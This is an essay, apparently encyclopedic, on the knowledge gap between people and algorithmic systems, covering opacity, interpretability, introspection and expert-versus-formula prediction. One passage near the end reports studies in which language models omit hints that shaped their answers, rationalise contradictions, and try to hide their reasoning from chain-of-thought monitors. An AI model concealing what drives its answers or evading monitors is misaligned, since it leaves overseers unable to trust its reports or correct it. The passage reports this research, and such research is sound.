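# The knowledge gap between human minds and large algorithmic systems

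## What is the gap, and what lies on each side of it?

An epistemic asymmetry is a lasting difference between two parties in what they can find out, follow or check. It exists between patients and their doctors, and between car owners and their mechanics. Since the mid-twentieth century it has also existed between people and computers, and it has widened as programs have come to process more data, in more steps, than any person or team can retrace. Banks, hospitals and laboratories now act on the results. The algorithmic system on the far side of the gap consists of a program, its data, its trained parameters (the adjustable numbers that fix its behaviour), and the people and institutions that run it. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, compares the asymmetry between AI systems and their users, in certain domains, to the one between experts and laypeople. The comparison is limited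 because an expert, unlike an AI system, has the same kind of memory as a layperson and the same number of hours in the day.

### Bounded and situated knowers

Economic theory long assumed an "economic man" who knows the available options, can rank every outcome and can compute the best choice. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could, make such computations in choices that are at all complex. He wanted a theory of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing capacity organisms really have. He introduced the term "bounded rationality" for this proposal in 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

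Simon gives the example of a person selling a house, with offers arriving one at a time. The best possible rule works backward from the last day on which the house could sell. On each day, the seller should accept any offer above the price they could expect by waiting and choosing optimally from then on. To compute that price, the seller would need to know how likely every offer is on every later day, which nobody does. A real seller sets a high price, watches what comes in, adjusts, and takes the first offer that is good enough. Simon calls this satisficing, and he calls the threshold for a good enough offer the aspiration level. It tends to rise when good options are easy to find and fall when they are scarce.

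Satisficing can save a great deal of effort. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal sequences. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he could choose in two test positions after examining fewer than 100 sequences. Satisficing doesn't guarantee the best option, or even that a satisfactory one exists, but it can still be sensible. The statistician Leonard Savage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagined someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Perfect rationality would require computing the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

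Working memory, the store that keeps material active while a person thinks with it, is one source of these bounds. The psychologist George Miller put its limit at about seven items in 1956, and Nelson Cowan later lowered it to about four, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* recounts. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) still gives a limit of three or four items or well-learned chunks. A chunk is a group that a person remembers as one unit. Eight separate words are hard to hold in mind, but paired up as "yellow dog" or "city park" they make only four chunks. According to *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*, Miller offered his figure cautiously, and psychologists still argue over how to define and measure the limit. Whichever figure is right, a person who checks a long computation has to do it on paper, a few items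 at a time.

Agents with bodies, in particular places, necessarily lack information, a condition the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calls the "finitary predicament". But having a body in a particular place also provides information. Situated knowledge is knowledge that depends on a person's place, body, role or local experience, and people often leave it unwritten. For example, a night nurse notices that a patient is quieter than yesterday, and a wheelchair user knows which "accessible" entrance has a locked gate. Donna Haraway, a historian of science, argued in the 1988 essay *Situated Knowledges* that all knowledge comes from some such position. Situated knowledge can be wrong, but some of what people know this way is missing from any collection of text, however large.

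### Written programs and trained models

Suppose a bank wants software that estimates house prices. A programmer could write by hand a rule that multiplies the floor area by $3,000 and takes off ten percent if the roof is old. Anyone who reads code can find that rule, ask why the figure is ten, and change it.

The bank's engineers could instead train a model. They collect records of past sales and choose a formula whose parameters start at arbitrary values. A training program then goes through the records, compares the formula's output with the true price, and shifts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error.

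The simplest model has one parameter *w*, the price per square metre in thousands of dollars, and predicts a price of *w* × area. Suppose *w* starts at 2 and the first record is a house of 100 square metres that sold for $300,000. The model predicts 200 thousand dollars, which is 100 thousand too low. If the engineers measure error by its square, the slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × 100 × (200 − 300) = −20,000. The training program multiplies the slope by a small step size, say 0.00001, and subtracts the result from *w*, which becomes 2.2. The prediction for the same house rises to 220 thousand. After many records, *w* settles near the value that best fits the sales. The engineers then fix *w* and apply the model to houses that have not yet sold.

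A large language model can have a trillion or more parameters instead of one, and its data are mostly human writing. In the first stage of training, the program adjusts the parameters so that the model gives a high probability to the word that comes next in the text. The arithmetic is like the step from 2 to 2.2, but on a larger scale. Engineers write the training procedure, but nobody chooses the final value of any parameter, and no note in the code explains it.

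Researchers disagree about whether such a procedure can yield knowledge. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a generative model separates likely continuations from unlikely ones, not true ones from false. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) raises an objection to its own thesis, that a model's factual output may deserve tentative trust because it draws on training text that includes the evidence-based work of scientists and historians. These two positions are closer than they look, because where careful people wrote the text, the likely continuation is often the true one. Developers also train models further on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, so the sceptical description fits the first stage of training better than the whole process.

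### How large the difference is

A person reading the parameters of a trillion-parameter model at one per second, without sleeping, would need about 31,700 years to finish (10<sup>12</sup> parameters ÷ 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds per year).

One parameter a second is a generous estimate of reading speed. Engineers commonly store a parameter in 16 bits, each the answer to one yes-or-no question, so the reader would be absorbing 16 bits a second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour as a whole runs at about 10 bits a second. An expert typist, for example, produces two words a second at five characters a word, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which makes 10 bits a second. A record-holder who memorized a shuffled deck of cards took in about 18 bits a second. The senses gather around 10<sup>9</sup>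 bits a second, a hundred million times more than a person uses in acting.

Ten bits a second is a round figure, and Zheng and Meister's own table lists reading at 28 to 45. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Checking a machine's work is deliberate thought, so the low figure is the relevant one.

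About 32,000 readers could divide the model's parameters among themselves and read them all within a year, but each would know only a small part of the model. The reading also wouldn't explain much, because the effect of one parameter depends on the values of the others.

### Opacity and the anthropocentric predicament

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave this situation its standard vocabulary while writing about computer simulations, programs that imitate a system such as the weather by calculating its states step by step. The 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* used a single term, "epistemically opaque". Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, an article that appeared in print in 2009, distinguished a weaker sense from a stronger one:

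- A process is *epistemically opaque* to a knower X at a time t just in case X does not, at t, know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", meaning those that bear on whether the result is right.
- A process is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know all of those elements.

On these definitions, opacity is a relation between a process and a knower. A step in a proof may be a relevant element for a student but too trivial to count for a professor. A single unknown relevant element is enough for ordinary opacity, so most people's phones are opaque to them. Study can remove ordinary opacity but never essential opacity, which is the kind Humphreys's argument depends on.

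The article was a reply to Roman Frigg and Julian Reiss, who held that simulations raise few if any new philosophical problems. Humphreys answered that no human being can examine and justify every element of the computation behind a simulation's output, and that theoretical science had no such processes before the 1940s. Scientists had already divided their labour before then. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes how Gaspard de Prony organized human computers during the French Revolution to produce large mathematical tables. Each person knew only their own step, but a master mathematician could in principle check every one. No one can do this for a modern simulation, and a trained model is even harder to check because people did not write the rule it follows.

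A critic could reply that each step remains checkable "in principle", given enough time. Humphreys had little patience with this, and the 31,700 years show why. Every single parameter is legible, but a short life and a slow rate of reading belong to what a human being is. (People can fail to see into a system for other reasons too, trade secrecy among them.)

Simon had asked how a limited agent should choose, and Humphreys asked how such an agent should judge methods that exceed its own abilities, a problem Humphreys called the "anthropocentric predicament". Humphreys held that humans are no longer the superior epistemic authorities in a growing number of sciences, though philosophers still treat knowledge as something that humans produce and hold. The problem comes up in two settings. In the *hybrid scenario*, machines carry out at least part of the science and people work with it, so its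 models and displays have to suit human minds as well as computers. In the *automated scenario*, machines do all of the science, so an account of it can leave out human cognitive abilities. Humphreys thought the automated scenario more interesting but confined the argument to the hybrid one, expecting it to last for the near term. Whether people then lose their standing as knowers is a separate question.

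### Knowledge, justification and understanding

A sailor reads in a tide table that high water comes at 14:10, and it does. The sailor *knows that* high water is at 14:10. The belief has *justification*, which makes it reasonable rather than a lucky guess, because the publisher's tables have been right for years. If the table has a misprint, the sailor's belief is still reasonable, but it is false and so is not knowledge. *Understanding* is a grasp of how the moon, the sun and the shape of the harbour together produce that time. The sailor may have no such understanding, while a physics student may understand tides well but have no idea when to sail.

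Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that whatever justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer, so the sailor must be able to point to the table's record. Externalists hold that facts such as the table's reliability may justify the belief, even if the sailor has never thought about them. Most people trust their eyes and their neighbours without checking either, and Tyler Burge argues that they have an "entitlement" to do so, other things being equal. Some philosophers extend this entitlement to computer simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), John Symons and Ramón Alvarado object that good grounds for trusting mathematics do not by themselves justify trusting a device built to do it.

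An opaque system most directly threatens understanding. People may still be justified in believing its output, as the sailor is in believing the tide table, which is the reason to distinguish justification from understanding.

### Three gaps that people run together

The gap in *information held* is the difference between what each side has on record. *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019) estimates that someone who reads two books a week for 70 years gets through 7,280 of them. At 100,000 words a book, that is about 730 million words. Developers train large language models on trillions of words, and ten trillion is nearly 14,000 times what that person reads. But the nurse and the wheelchair user hold information that no developer has, so each side lacks some of what the other holds.

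The gap in *processing capacity* concerns what each side can do with information. Raw hardware is a poor measure of this gap. By one estimate in the same 2019 work, the brain performs 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> logical operations a second, while a single data-centre chip performs on the order of 10<sup>15</sup> arithmetic operations a second. People fall behind in slow, deliberate thought, when they follow an argument line by line.

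Law, contract and money create the gap in *power to demand an answer*. A lender can require payslips and bank statements from an applicant, who may have no means of making the lender explain a refusal. This gap existed when clerks kept the files on paper, and it doesn't come from differences between brains and computers.

Fixing one gap can leave the others unchanged. If the lender published every parameter of its model, the applicant would have the information but no way to process it. A better checking tool doesn't help an applicant whom the lender is free to ignore. A legal right to an explanation does little for the applicant if nobody at the lender can trace how the model reached its output.

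The difference between people and algorithmic systems therefore raises three questions. Who can know something when the only complete way to establish it depends on a machine? What justifies a belief formed in this way? How can people review decisions they make with machines whose work they cannot follow?

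## What can people not see inside these systems, and are human minds any clearer?

Humphreys defined opacity as a lack of knowledge about a process, a definition that allows for many causes. How to remove the opacity depends on the cause. If a company keeps its files secret, a court can order it to open them, but one person would still need 31,700 years to read a trillion parameters.

In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell traces the opacity of machine learning to three sources. Companies and governments keep systems secret to protect an advantage or stop people from gaming them. Most people lack the skill to read code. And trained models calculate at a scale and in a way that doesn't match human reasoning, so even an expert with full access may be unable to explain a given output. Disclosure or a confidential audit can address secrecy, and education can slowly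 address the lack of skill. Burrell offers no comparable remedy for the problem of scale. Engineers can use a simpler model with fewer inputs, though it is often less accurate, or institutions can keep machine learning out of their most serious decisions.

### Open at one level and closed at another

Secrecy and lack of skill are lesser obstacles for the people who built a system. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, Creel asks what even the builders cannot see, and distinguishes between knowing the algorithm, knowing the code, and knowing a single run of the program.

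*Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the rule that turns inputs into outputs. When the bank's house-price model has one parameter, the bank knows the whole rule, which is to multiply the area by $3,000 a square metre. Suppose the bank replaces this model with a neural network, a model made of layers of simple connected units. The network has a million parameters and takes in photographs, addresses and building records. The engineers know the training procedure and can follow every multiplication for any one house, but they can't state the rule the network has learned, so they lack functional transparency.

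*Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out the rule. The bank's programmers might call a ready-made function that treats a missing area as zero when they expected it to skip the record. The function returns a number either way, and rereading their own code won't expose the mistake, because the mistake is a mismatch between what they expected and what somebody else wrote. Creel gives a real case from cosmology. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that nobody in the field had known about.

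*Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its actual data and hardware. If a clerk types 110 square metres instead of 100, the simple model returns $330,000 instead of $300,000. The rule and the code are both correct, so only someone who looks at that run can find the error. Hardware also causes such errors. Cosmic rays flip bits in the electronics of telescopes on high-altitude balloons, so these experiments use circuits that can detect and repair the flips. A fault can also affect a whole data set, and nobody could find it by reading the algorithm or the code. For example, some courts use risk scores that count a defendant's prior arrests. Where police arrest one racial group more often for the same conduct, the scores carry that difference into sentencing.

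Creel mainly argues that people can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. The 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* had advised scientists to stop insisting on transparency where they can't get it, and to improve opaque models by trial and error. Creel thinks scientists who follow this advice would give up too early, since partial transparency is often available and may be enough for the purpose. For example, a homeowner who disputes one valuation needs to see the data from that run, while a regulator who suspects the model marks down certain neighbourhoods needs to know the rule.

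### How a network computes and what it has picked up on

Someone can know what a network has learned from its data without knowing how it computes its results, or the reverse. An engineer who tests the bank's network on retouched photographs might discover that it marks down houses with rubbish bins outside, and still have no idea which parameters are responsible. A colleague could trace every calculation without noticing that the bins affect the result.

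In a well-documented example from particle physics, *Searching for Exotic Particles in High-Energy Physics with Deep Learning*, Baldi, Sadowski and Whiteson (2014) trained several kinds of model to pick out rare events in simulated collisions. They supplied either basic measurements, such as the momentum of each particle, or quantities that physicists had devised from those measurements, such as the mass of a particle that had already decayed. The older methods did much better with the physicists' quantities. The deep network did nearly as well without them as with them, and the researchers concluded that it had learned the same information from the basic measurements.

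They could draw that conclusion because they already had the concepts. If a network succeeds by using a pattern nobody has a concept for, scientists may make a discovery they can't explain. Better tools for tracing the calculations would not be enough, because somebody would still have to work out what the pattern is and connect it to a mechanism in the world.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argues that a process can remain opaque even to someone who knows all its calculations. He imagines a super-scientist called Susan who knows every relevant computation in a simulation and has checked them all. Susan knows that a variable exceeded 1 at one step, and that one step earlier it exceeded 0.8 and two other variables each exceeded 0.1. She may still not understand that the earlier values are the reason for the later one, or be able to say what would have happened had one calculation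 gone differently. Beisbart therefore defines a method's opacity as how hard it is for humans to know and understand why its results come about.

One of Beisbart's examples is a British climate model that predicted an average sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. An explanation of this result could refer to the computer's electrical states, to its computations, or to the modelled oceans and atmosphere. The first two explanations are far too long for anyone to know. A climate scientist can know the third, and so know why the model gave 0.44 metres, provided that tests have shown the program solves its equations accurately enough. But the scientist may still be unable to say what figure the model would have given with different assumptions about clouds.

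Trained networks are harder to explain than simulations. The climate model starts from a description of the climate, so its variables stand for things like temperature and pressure. The bank's network starts from sales records, and nobody has said what its parameters stand for. So the one kind of explanation people can give for the simulation isn't available for the network, unless researchers can reconstruct it after training.

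### Is the observer to blame?

Humphreys explained essential opacity by the nature of the knower. *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt* instead argues that simulations are hard to follow because their developers neglected good software engineering, and that this neglect accumulates like a debt. Climate models partly support this view. Creel describes how programmers add new parts to them over time and keep them running with "kludges", local patches that work but have no basis in the theory. Cleaner engineering would remove some of this opacity, but it would do little for a trained network, whose code can be short and tidy while its parameters remain unreadable.

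Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from the observer's limits and would not change if those limits did. A simple case would be a cosmic ray flipping a bit without any instrument logging it. Even a reader with unlimited time and memory may be unable to tell which bit changed. Training the reader further would not help, though better equipment might. The process would also be opaque by Humphreys's definition, since nobody knows all of its relevant elements. Alvarado and Humphreys disagree about what explains the opacity, and therefore about where to look for a remedy.

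Opacity may also be a matter of degree, as San Pedro proposes in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. If so, people may be able to reduce even essential opacity without ever removing it, which gives researchers a reason to work on systems they will never fully understand.

### The dispute over novelty

In *The Philosophy of Simulation*, Frigg and Reiss accept that computer simulation is an important scientific tool but deny that it calls for a new philosophy of science. Other writers had said that simulations create a kind of parallel world in which to experiment. Frigg and Reiss answer that researchers also study a stand-in and draw conclusions about something else when they experiment on mice to find out whether smoking causes cancer in people, or test a model wing in a wind tunnel.

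They make a similar point about meaning with a double pendulum, a pendulum whose arm has a hinge in the middle. A person can solve the equation on paper when the hinge is locked, but only a computer can produce the numbers when it is free. The symbol α stands for the angle at the hinge in both cases, so the computer changes how people solve the equation but not what the equation is about.

Humphreys replied that giving symbols a meaning is only part of applying a model. Applying it also requires deriving a prediction from the equation, and in a simulation a machine does this in steps people cannot check. Frigg and Reiss had supposed that a mathematician might one day find an exact solution for the free pendulum, and held that this would not change the model's relation to the world. Humphreys thought it would, because the opacity would disappear.

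The two sides are closer than they sound. Frigg and Reiss grant that simulations bring one new difficulty into modelling. If a model solved on paper doesn't fit the data, its assumptions must be wrong, barring a mistake in the algebra. If a simulation doesn't fit, the assumptions or the computation may be wrong, and even if it does fit, two errors may have cancelled out. This difficulty is close to what Humphreys means by opacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a debate that has shifted for decades between treating simulations as an extension of modelling and as similar to experiments.

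The case against novelty is weaker for trained networks. The pendulum argument depends on a person having given α a meaning before anyone solved anything, and a network's parameters have no such meaning.

### What researchers can recover from a large model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained model do. Some methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. One of these, LIME, makes small changes to an input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. Creel describes its use on systems that diagnose illness, where it gives doctors a rationale for each diagnosis. The formula approximates the model's behaviour for cases close to the patient's, but it may look nothing like the model's actual calculation.

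Other methods examine a model's internal workings. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, therefore trained a second model to imitate parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The second model uses a much larger set of units, called features. Only a few features are active at once, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. The researchers then traced which features influenced which others in producing a given answer.

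In one experiment, researchers asked a language model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features related to Texas became active and contributed to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the answer changed to Sacramento, which shows that the features affected the answer and did not merely accompany it.

The researchers also examined how the model adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the sum, another calculated its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That description is common in the human writing it learned from, but it doesn't match the calculation the researchers traced.

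These results are real but partial. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are among the successes. Understanding how the model processed a single prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of human work, and a model that writes code all afternoon produces far more text. The second model only approximates the original, so some of the original's calculation remains unexplained. Interpretability can show that a particular concept played a part in a particular answer. It can't yet fully explain how a large model reaches its outputs, or guarantee that its explanations omit nothing important.

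Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, compares failures involving language models with air crashes. Crash investigators work back from the wreckage and the flight recorder to a cause. Schliesser sees no equivalent of the flight recorder for language models, so an organisation may establish that a model's output contributed to a failure without learning what inside the model produced it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran commented that relying on a language model is opaque in much the same way as relying on a human expert, and Schliesser agreed.

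### The double-standard argument

If human experts are opaque too, it may be unfair to demand more of machines. Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers are. A loan officer may warm to an applicant who is well dressed, then cite the applicant's savings as the reason for the decision. When officials justify a decision in a few sentences, nobody asks for a record of what happened in their brains. On this view, similar explanations should usually be enough when a machine makes the decision.

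Public attitudes do seem to differ in the way this argument assumes. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports an explanation, that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* sets out the double standard argument as two premises. The first is that opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones. The second is that, if they are, the concern that they should be more transparent is mistaken. Experiments provide evidence relevant to the first premise.

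### How well people explain their own choices

The classic evidence comes from the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, they laid out four identical pairs of stockings in a shop and asked passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

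In another study, students memorized pairs of words and then named examples of various products. Some pairs were meant to prompt a particular answer, such as "ocean–moon" for the detergent Tide. These pairs doubled the share of target answers, from 10 to 20 percent. The students hardly ever cited the word pairs, and instead said that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often infer the causes of their judgments from general beliefs about what usually causes such judgments, rather than observing the causes directly. An outsider with the same beliefs would give much the same explanation.

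The numbers support a more modest conclusion than the title suggests. If 10 percent of students would have said "Tide" without a prompt, then about half of those who said it after the prompt would have said it anyway, and "my mother uses it" may be a good explanation for them. The psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks, in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), question the stocking study too. Shoppers may have inspected the pairs from left to right and switched their preference to each new pair unless it seemed worse. They would then have been right to deny choosing by position, although position affected the outcome.

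Later experiments avoid some of these problems by having people explain a choice they never made. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Johansson, Hall, Sikström and colleagues, 2005), 120 people saw fifteen pairs of photographs of faces and picked the more attractive face in each pair. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but in three of the fifteen trials used sleight of hand to give them the rejected one instead. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 13 percent of these trials, and in no more than 26 percent even counting people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. The others gave reasons for the choice, and some of them mentioned features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

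The effect, called choice blindness, also appears with more serious questions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg used a trick questionnaire that reversed two of each participant's answers about moral issues. Sixty-nine percent of participants missed at least one of the reversals, and many then argued for the opposite of what they had marked minutes earlier.

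Choice blindness shows that people can give a fluent, sincere explanation that cannot describe what caused their choice, but not that their explanations of real choices are usually wrong. Two strangers' faces may also be nearly equal in appeal, and few people would miss a swap involving someone they knew well.

### How well written reasoning explains a model's answer

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, but this text can omit things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using a design much like that of the word-pair study. They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option. When the answer switched to the hinted option, they checked whether the written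 reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, it did so in 25 percent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek R1. The reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so brevity did not explain the omissions.

Models can also rationalise without any planted hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether river A is longer than river B and whether B is longer than A. Models sometimes answered yes to both, each time with a plausible argument. The rate of such contradictions was 13 percent for GPT-4o mini but only 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

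Written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Emmons, Jenner, Elson and colleagues found in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when the task was too hard to complete without writing out the steps. Similarly, Herbert Simon and the psychologist Anders Ericsson argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report fairly well on what they are attending to while solving a problem, but much less well on why they did something earlier.

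Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues (2025), including some at the UK AI Security Institute, warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that the usefulness of written reasoning is fragile. If developers reward models only for correct results, the reasoning may drift away from readable language, and some newer designs could let models reason without writing anything down.

### Where the comparison breaks down

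The first premise of the double-standard argument therefore has good support when it comes to the reasons people and models give for their decisions. A loan officer's explanation and a model's explanation can both be plausible and relevant but wrong about the cause. Anyone who accepts a person's explanation as proof of what drove a decision has little basis for rejecting a machine's, and it would be better to treat neither as proof.

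The comparison fails for other kinds of access, where the machine is often easier to examine. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position affected shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it affected, because nobody can return a shopper to the same moment with the stockings rearranged. Engineers can run a model on the same loan application a thousand times and change only the applicant's postcode. They can also alter the model's internal state and know exactly what they altered. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey artificially activated a chosen concept inside a model and asked whether it detected anything unusual, which is a more controlled test of introspection than psychologists can run on a person. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, identified the concept about 20 percent of the time.

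People know from long experience what tends to make a person tired, biased or careless, which helps them decide when to doubt a colleague. That experience is a poor guide to a model that can solve a hard problem and then fail because of a change in wording that no human reader would notice.

The second premise is weaker still. Even if people and machines were equally opaque, it would still be reasonable to ask for clearer machines, because people design machines and can design them differently. When an artefact fails because of a technical detail, an explanation in terms of goals and reasons may not locate the fault. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed their noses down. The software was meant to keep the aircraft from climbing too steeply, which explains its behaviour in terms of a goal, but the engineers who had to fix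 it needed to know that it relied on a single sensor, which had given a false reading.

The number of decisions that depend on one system also matters. Two loan officers have different hunches and make different mistakes, so an applicant can try one if the other refuses. If every branch of the bank runs the same network, the bins outside a house lower its valuation at every branch. Once engineers discover this, they can correct it in all the branches on the same day, which no bank can do with its staff's hunches.

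## Where do the systems outdo people, and where do people know more?

The bank may find its network easier to examine than its loan officers, but it also needs to know which predicts better. Researchers have compared experts with formulas for most of a century, and which is more accurate depends heavily on the task.

### Formulas against experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared two ways of predicting what a person would do, such as whether a student would get good grades or a released prisoner would offend again. In the clinical method, an expert judges the facts about someone, while in the statistical method, a clerk puts them into a fixed formula. The formula did at least as well as the expert in all but one of the studies. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), Meehl also had to persuade other psychologists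 that the comparison was a problem worth studying.

A later review of 136 studies, Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, also found formulas almost always equal or superior to human judgment. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the average advantage at about 10 percent in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*. Formulas did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts did in only 6 to 16 percent. The two were about equal in the rest, so the case for formulas rests partly on their lower cost. Experts did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview with the person, which suggests that extra information can make their predictions worse.

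A crude formula can beat a trained expert because it treats like cases alike, and people often don't. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of judges in Louisiana who gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. Suppose an expert's way of weighing the facts would correlate 0.5 with the outcome if applied consistently. If the expert's judgments of the same cases on two occasions correlate only 0.64, the correlation with the outcome drops to 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted formulas to the diagnoses of 29 clinicians, and most of the formulas were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

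The exact weights in the formula matter little. In the 1970s the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that formulas often beat experts even when every factor counts equally, provided that somebody has chosen sensible factors and knows whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Experts are good at choosing the factors but much less good at combining them. Equal weights work because predictors tend to rise and fall together. For example, if two test scores on the same scale have a correlation of 0.5, a total that counts the first score double has a correlation of 0.98 with a total that counts both equally, so the two totals rank people almost identically.

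### Patterns that experts cannot see

Meehl's formulas used facts that people had already noticed and written down, but a network trained on raw images can find patterns that nobody has noticed. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network on photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and found that it could tell men's eyes from women's with an AUC of 0.97. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen member of one group higher than a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Ophthalmologists can't tell men's eyes from women's in these photographs better than chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*.

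Researchers have since explained part of the result. Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2026), in *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, describe a formula that predicts a person's sex from 42 measurements of the retina. Women tend to have a more oval optic disc (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), blood vessels closer to the centre of vision, and a greener colour around the disc. The formula is right for 80.4 percent of people over 40, but for only 63.2 percent of children aged about eight.

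Yamashita and colleagues compare the 80.4 percent with an accuracy of 97 percent for AI. This comparison exaggerates how much is still unexplained, because the AI figure is an AUC of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 91 percent if the scores of both sexes follow bell curves of equal width. Networks also do worse on photographs from sources they weren't trained on. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one that was right 86.5 percent of the time on photographs from the source of its training data and 78.6 percent of the time on photographs from elsewhere.

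A similar finding about X-rays was more troubling, because radiologists had assumed that the images carry almost no sign of a patient's race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race, and reached AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays. They looked for the cue, but body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and build together gave no more than 0.65. The networks could usually predict race from one ninth of the image, and they succeeded even on images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays. The team never isolated a feature that explained the result.

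There are now several candidate explanations for how the networks identify race from medical images. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) points to the volume of the upper lungs, how clearly the bones show up, and the position of the collarbones. Collarbone position may reflect whether the beam entered from the patient's front or back, which often depends on whether the patient is well enough to stand. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) reports that a count of the grey levels in an image, without any anatomy, is enough to identify race, and that the direction of the view is a major contributor. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes that the networks rely largely on such non-biological differences.

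That is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Gichoya and colleagues found that networks still recognised race when all the images came from one hospital or one type of equipment, although the view can vary between patients there too. It is also unclear whether diagnostic models use race. Gichoya and colleagues thought they appeared to, but *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* reports that models trained to diagnose a single disease encode race about as strongly as a model trained on ordinary photographs, so they had learned little or nothing about race from the diagnostic task.

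### Storms and world events

Hurricane forecasting allows a comparison between machines and practised experts, which these cases don't, because nobody trains doctors to guess sex from a retina. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have long experience, and they learn within days whether they were right.

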